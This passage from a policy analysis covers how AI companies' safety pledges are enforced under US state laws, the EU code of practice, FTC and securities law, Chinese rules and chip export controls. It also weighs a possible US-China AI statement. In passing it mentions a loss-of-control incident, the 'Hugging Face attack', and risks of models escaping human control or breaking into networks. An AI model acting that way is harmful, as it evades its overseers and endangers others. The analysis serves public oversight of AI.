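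In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place auditors inside laboratories and require a tested "kill switch" for frontier models. Another proposal would extend incident reporting to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. This proposal suggests that California officials doubt whether SB 53 covers such an attack. The recommendations do not appear to be public yet, and changing SB 53's definition of an incident would take a new law.

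### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could override all of these laws. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that pre-empts (displaces) it, and the US Constitution would make the others give way too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI by executive order. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal replacement.

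An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York enacted the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois followed in July 2026 despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration. In July 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. By early December 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed any law overriding the three frontier AI laws, and no court appeared to have struck them down.

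Courts could limit these laws. Companies might argue that a state is regulating business far beyond its borders, or that the duty to publish risk assessments violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle certain kinds of content. A requirement to report a model's technical risks should be easier to defend, because those reports are further from political opinion.

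The industry is divided over state rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they could add to a patchwork of standards. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Newsom also called for national rules when he signed the laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

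There is a good case for one national rule, since a developer now has to report the same incident to different offices by different deadlines. The three states can already let a developer meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois will accept a federal system only if it also requires equivalent audits. Congress would not have to respect that condition. The accord is not a law, so it cannot override state laws by itself. But if Congress wrote the accord's vague terms into law and barred states from going further, developers could lose the legal duty to follow their frameworks.

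### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, most providers have had to keep technical documentation, respect copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

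A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter requires more than SB 53 does. Signatories must write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators assess each model. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other serious harm. Signatories have to publish a summary of their framework only if this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so Mistral may have given regulators a framework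 that outside reviewers could not find.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission must show that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. A provider commits no offence merely by breaking the code, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it obeyed the Act. The Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if necessary, make the provider restrict or withdraw it.

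These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules. Four months is too little time to conclude that it will not, because its investigations of large technology companies often take years.

### Misleading customers or investors

Two older US laws can apply to a safety pledge even if no AI statute does. One is the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

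A broken promise does not automatically meet this test, because the company may have meant to keep it at the time and failed later. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had never planned to do what it promised, or if it kept advertising a safeguard after dropping it. A court can check a claim such as "an independent laboratory tests every model before release," but "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to mislead anybody.

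The FTC would also have to connect the pledge to customers. A hospital might choose an AI supplier partly because of its outside audits, but someone who wants help with an essay probably wouldn't. The company could argue that a document signed at the White House was a statement about public policy and not aimed at customers. That argument would be weaker if the company's sales staff used the pledge to win contracts.

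The FTC has used voluntary codes in this way before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle a complaint that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The complaint also cited Google's membership in an advertising group whose code required members to disclose their data practices honestly. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. A first offence under the general ban usually leads to an order without a fine. The order can last 20 years, and violating it can be expensive. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over broken privacy promises.

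Investors can sue a company under a securities rule against fraud. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on the statement when trading and lost money when the truth came out. The rule covers listed companies and private companies that sell shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring cases, and it does not have to prove that investors lost money.

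Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements of values. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against Hewlett-Packard investors who had relied on the company's code of ethics, because such a code expresses aspirations. By contrast, after an explosion at Massey Energy's West Virginia mine killed 29 workers in 2010, investors alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record, and its new owner settled for $265 million. A court can check the facts in a coal company's accident record, and it could also check an AI company's statement that it had completed a particular test.

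A company that misses a deadline is usually safer saying nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not break this securities rule. The company can still break the rule by making a statement that is misleading because it leaves out a fact.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By early December the FTC did not appear to have accused any of the companies of breaking the law, and it is unclear whether the inquiry covers their safety pledges. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is suspicious of the laboratories' motives, so the agency may be at least as interested in competition as in broken promises.

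### One broken promise under three sets of rules

Suppose a signatory to the accord announces that it will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and still has none in February 2027.

If the company breaks its word, the accord alone doesn't require anyone to act. Journalists may report it, and the company's board committee might ask why, if the committee exists by then. But no agency has to investigate, and customers can't sue for breach of the accord.

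Illinois could not punish the company in February 2027 either, because the state's audit requirement begins only in January 2028. The company might argue that it had until the end of 2028 to hire its first auditor. After that, the attorney general would only have to show that the company is a large frontier developer and has had no independent audit. It would not matter what the company promised at the White House, whether it meant to keep the promise or whether anyone suffered harm.

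The maximum fine may still be too small. If an audit cost $2 million, the company would save money by skipping the first one and paying the $1 million maximum. Skipping five annual audits would save $10 million but could lead to fines of up to $13 million, at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the next four. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large developer than either sum.

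Under the FTC Act, the outcome depends on what the company told its customers. If it sincerely planned to hire an auditor but negotiations over access to its records broke down, the missed deadline would be weak evidence of deception. But if the company still told hospitals on its website in February that an external auditor monitored its models, the FTC would have a strong case. The FTC would probably order the company to stop making the claim, with large penalties if it did so again. The order might not require the company to hire an auditor, because removing the false claim could be enough.

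### What binds Chinese developers

China relies more on control before launch. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their services and pass a security assessment. In practice this covers most popular chatbots. Under a 2024 technical document, companies were expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

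Most of the risks in these assessments concern a model's output, including threats to state power, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with visible marks and information hidden in the file.

None of these rules appears to require developers to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control, or to publish and follow a framework for such risks. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses both dangers, but it is only guidance. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but creates no specific duty for frontier models. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a lab's internal tests of AI agents.

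Chinese regulators can keep a service off the market if they dislike the results of its assessment, whereas none of the three US state laws on frontier AI lets an official reject a model as too dangerous. Beijing could probably add tests for frontier risks to its existing assessments without passing a new law.

American and European rules can also apply to Chinese companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold in California's SB 53, so the law would apply if Alibaba offered a large enough model there. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States, especially one that only publishes its model weights for others to download.

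## Whether a US-China statement would change what companies do

A joint US-China statement would not bind any company. It could change what companies do only through pressures they already respond to: fear of Chinese competitors, domestic law, the tests that officials and customers expect, or the cost of a trade dispute.

### The fear of handing China the lead

American officials often argue that restraint at home would let China win. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reported. Trump has also cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Dario Amodei wants much stricter rules than Trump but makes a similar argument. In an essay on 30 November, he rejected a pause in AI development partly because "we must not allow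 authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026).

A statement could weaken this argument if Beijing promised some restraint, Chinese developers practised it, and Americans believed they did. American companies or legislators might then accept a delay they would otherwise refuse.

How much delay American laboratories can tolerate depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei wrote that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is an estimate rather than a measurement, and it comes from an executive who also wants tighter export controls. Measurements have limits too. Researchers usually count how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score, so the result depends on the test and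 excludes unreleased models.

Anthropic has already delayed training its next frontier model without any promise from China. It moved the first stage from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months.

However, the delay made Anthropic lose ground mainly to other American companies. Amodei estimated that the leading US laboratories were no more than a few months apart, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic slows down alone, Google can keep the American lead over China. The argument about China therefore applies mostly to rules that slow every American laboratory at once, and a promise from Beijing would help such rules more than it would help one company's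 pledge.

Amodei wants Congress to impose such a rule, making companies wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own models. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three models, unless Chinese developers waited too. The actual delay would be shorter because people could keep working on the next model without the new one's help, but a delay that recurs with every model is still much harder to accept alone than a single delay.

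A promise by Beijing to impose the same wait would be almost impossible to check, because a laboratory could put a new model to work on its successor without outsiders knowing. An American official who thinks the winner takes everything would give it little weight. A promise to test models before release would be easier to believe, since outsiders can at least see the release.

Amodei proposes keeping China behind in AI. He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, which he says would give American companies room to be more careful. This approach doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, but the controls have to work. It could also make a joint statement harder to reach.

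If a company restored a safeguard that it had dropped because of competition, and cited matching Chinese conduct as the reason, that would show the statement had weakened the argument about China. So would a legislator voting for a bill that they had opposed because of China. Praise for the statement from the company or the legislator would prove very little.

### Reporting duties at home

The incident channel depends on what companies report, so an official who kept learning of incidents from the newspapers would have a reason to ask for a reporting rule. To comply, companies would need people and software to spot incidents in time to report them.

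Events so far give little support to the idea that a US-China statement would change what companies do by prompting domestic rules. California, New York and Illinois adopted their reporting laws before the two governments announced the incident channel, and China tightened its own rules in November 2025. Accidents and domestic politics were evidently enough to prompt these changes.

The same caution will apply to whatever Congress does next. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters. Three serious bills on frontier AI have already been proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in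 the Commerce Department to oversee tests and would let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator would be well placed to collect incident reports. But if one of these bills passes in 2027, the elections and this year's break-ins will explain it better than a line in a fact sheet.

A statement might matter more when a bill reaches the president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. If he vetoed a reporting bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If Trump could describe the bill as carrying out his own agreement with Xi, he might find it easier to sign, and Republicans might find it easier to support.

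The clearest evidence for this route would be a US federal rule specifying which company reports officials must pass to Beijing, and how soon. In China, it would be a rule change requiring laboratories to report harm to other people's networks as well as their own. A general reporting law that did not mention the channel would be weaker evidence, because it would probably have passed anyway.

### A common way of testing models

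Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices. This could eventually produce a common standard, though EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the subject.

For an exchange of best practices to change what companies do, officials would first have to agree on which dangerous abilities to look for and how. Each government's testers would then have to use the agreed method, and companies would have to let the results affect a release. Officials could stop after the first step and still say they had exchanged best practices.

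The details of a test can matter more than its subject. Suppose both countries agree to test whether a model can break into a practice network, and one model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that lets it try once has a 2 per cent chance of seeing a break-in, while one that lets it try 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Both laboratories could follow the agreement and still report opposite results for the same model. A useful standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the result that counts as dangerous.

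The US government has not even told its own public how it tests models. Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (September 2026) that almost nobody knew what was in the government's framework for deciding which frontier models companies could release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the policy and sued, and the government released 132 pages of records that revealed only a little of it. Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass, and a good test of biological knowledge is partly a list of dangerous facts. But officials can't share a standard with Beijing while keeping its main terms secret. They could publish the procedure and keep the questions private.

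Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That probably means discussing methods before results. The first sign of success would be an American and a Chinese company reporting results from the same published test, run under the same conditions. It would be stronger evidence if a company then delayed a model because of its result.

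### Trade as the price of a breach

Because the same officials handle trade and AI, either government could in principle withhold a tariff cut, an export licence or a shipment of minerals if the other broke an AI promise. The government that broke the promise would then press its companies to comply. But most trade penalties would barely affect those companies; a tariff on soybeans, for example, hurts farmers.

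Chips are the exception. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give China-based companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit also applies to companies with parent companies in China and to companies from other restricted countries, including Russia and Iran.

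It equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, presumably a newer, faster type. Either amount is small, since a training run of 10^26 operations that takes 29,000 H100s about 100 days would take 750 of them more than ten years.

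The rules also require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027 if counted from the rules' publication on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

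Chinese developers have a lot to lose from US chip curbs. Before the curbs, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports these estimates, and also that shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent at one point the day after the curbs. Z.ai signed the Seoul safety commitments but still has no published framework, so a penalty of this kind would at least affect a company that hasn't kept its commitments.

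But Washington imposed the rules for reasons other than a broken promise on AI safety. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed them to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China rejects. He returned to the job 11 days later. The Commerce Department said only that it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing export controls.

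A penalty deters a breach only if keeping the promise makes the penalty less likely. Suppose new chip restrictions would do Beijing 10 units of harm, and it sees a 60 per cent chance of them if it keeps its AI promises and a 70 per cent chance if it breaks them. Breaking the promises then adds only one unit of expected harm. After November, Chinese officials have good reason to think restrictions will come whatever they do about AI safety.

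China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the new US chip restrictions and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry also said the rules contradicted what the two leaders had agreed. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials had already been complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each side therefore has an older complaint to settle before it uses any of its influence on AI safety.

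Bessent leads the AI dialogue, and Politico reported that he also pushed the new rules through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Department's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) took as a sign of a split inside the government. With both roles, Bessent could link the chip rules to the dialogue, for instance by easing access to rented chips for Chinese developers that passed an agreed test. Nobody in Washington appears to have proposed this, and many members of Congress want tighter controls.

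Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back earlier chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). An official who puts off one measure to protect a truce might also put off a complaint about a hidden AI incident.

A government would appear to be using trade to enforce an AI promise if it suspended a particular tariff cut or licence, named the breach, and restored the cut or licence once the other side had fixed the breach. In November, Washington imposed the penalty without alleging a breach of any AI promise.

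### How a statement could do harm, or nothing

A president who opposes regulation could present an agreement with Xi as a reason not to pass a law, or could say that American rules should wait until China adopts the same ones. The agreement would then displace a law covering every large developer, even though it would not itself apply to any of them. So far the September promises have not had this effect. Two of the three bills in Congress appeared in the first days of December, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei welcomed the accord but still asked for legislation, because one company's retreat from a voluntary promise is enough to put the public at risk. A full joint statement would be more likely to displace legislation, because it would look much more like a finished policy than two readouts do.

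Both governments could also use a statement to claim credit for leaving things as they are. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi was more careful, and spoke of managing AI for good and keeping it under human control. If Trump described China's position correctly, the two leaders could sign a statement without meaning to ask their companies for anything. If the published text gave developers no duties, that would be an immediate and strong sign of this.

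A statement may also lapse in the next dispute. The trade truce expires on 10 January, five weeks before the deadline for data centre licences, and some lawmakers want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. But the AI talks are more resilient than this suggests. Xi met Trump three days after the chip rules came out. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* observed that Beijing's account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips. Beijing was evidently willing to keep the two subjects separate, at least on that day.

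The collapse of a statement could leave companies less careful than if there had never been one. For example, a company might promise 60 days of tests as long as Chinese developers do the same. If a dispute over chips then ended the exchange of information, the company could no longer tell whether they were doing so, and under the terms of its promise, it could stop. Safety frameworks with clauses about rivals already carry a milder form of this risk.

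### Where the experts disagree

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow, and that China's hope of catching up complicates cooperation. Others place more value on regular contact. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought later agreements could build on even a modest one.

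The two camps partly agree, because McGuire also thinks that dialogue can build confidence and help governments understand the risks. They differ on what is holding the governments back. More meetings should lead to firmer promises if the governments don't understand the danger or what the other side fears, but not if each understands the danger and still expects to win. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests measuring progress by whether officials turn what the leaders agreed into working arrangements that no longer need a president to settle every dispute. A named office for the incident channel would be a modest start.

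Gilad Abiri wants the agenda to cover developers' duties before they release a model, because an incident notice helps only after something has gone wrong. David Sacks and other defenders of the White House accord would rather rely on what the companies have promised. The best practical argument for their view is speed, since six companies can hire auditors without waiting for Beijing to agree. They and Abiri disagree about whether companies will do enough before a release if no government requires it.

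OpenAI has provided some evidence for each side. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. No international agreement has produced anything comparable. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. It also involves only one company, which volunteered, while the case for a government rule rests on companies that would refuse outside assessment.

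Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing development is not enough and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build such systems safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his main factual disagreement with Casar is whether anyone can control them.

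An American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory, so a halt in both countries would need a treaty. Supporters and critics of such a treaty disagree about whether inspectors could find a hidden project before it succeeded. A successful trial inspection of a few declared data centres in each country would be some evidence for the supporters' view, but it would not show that inspectors could find an undeclared site.
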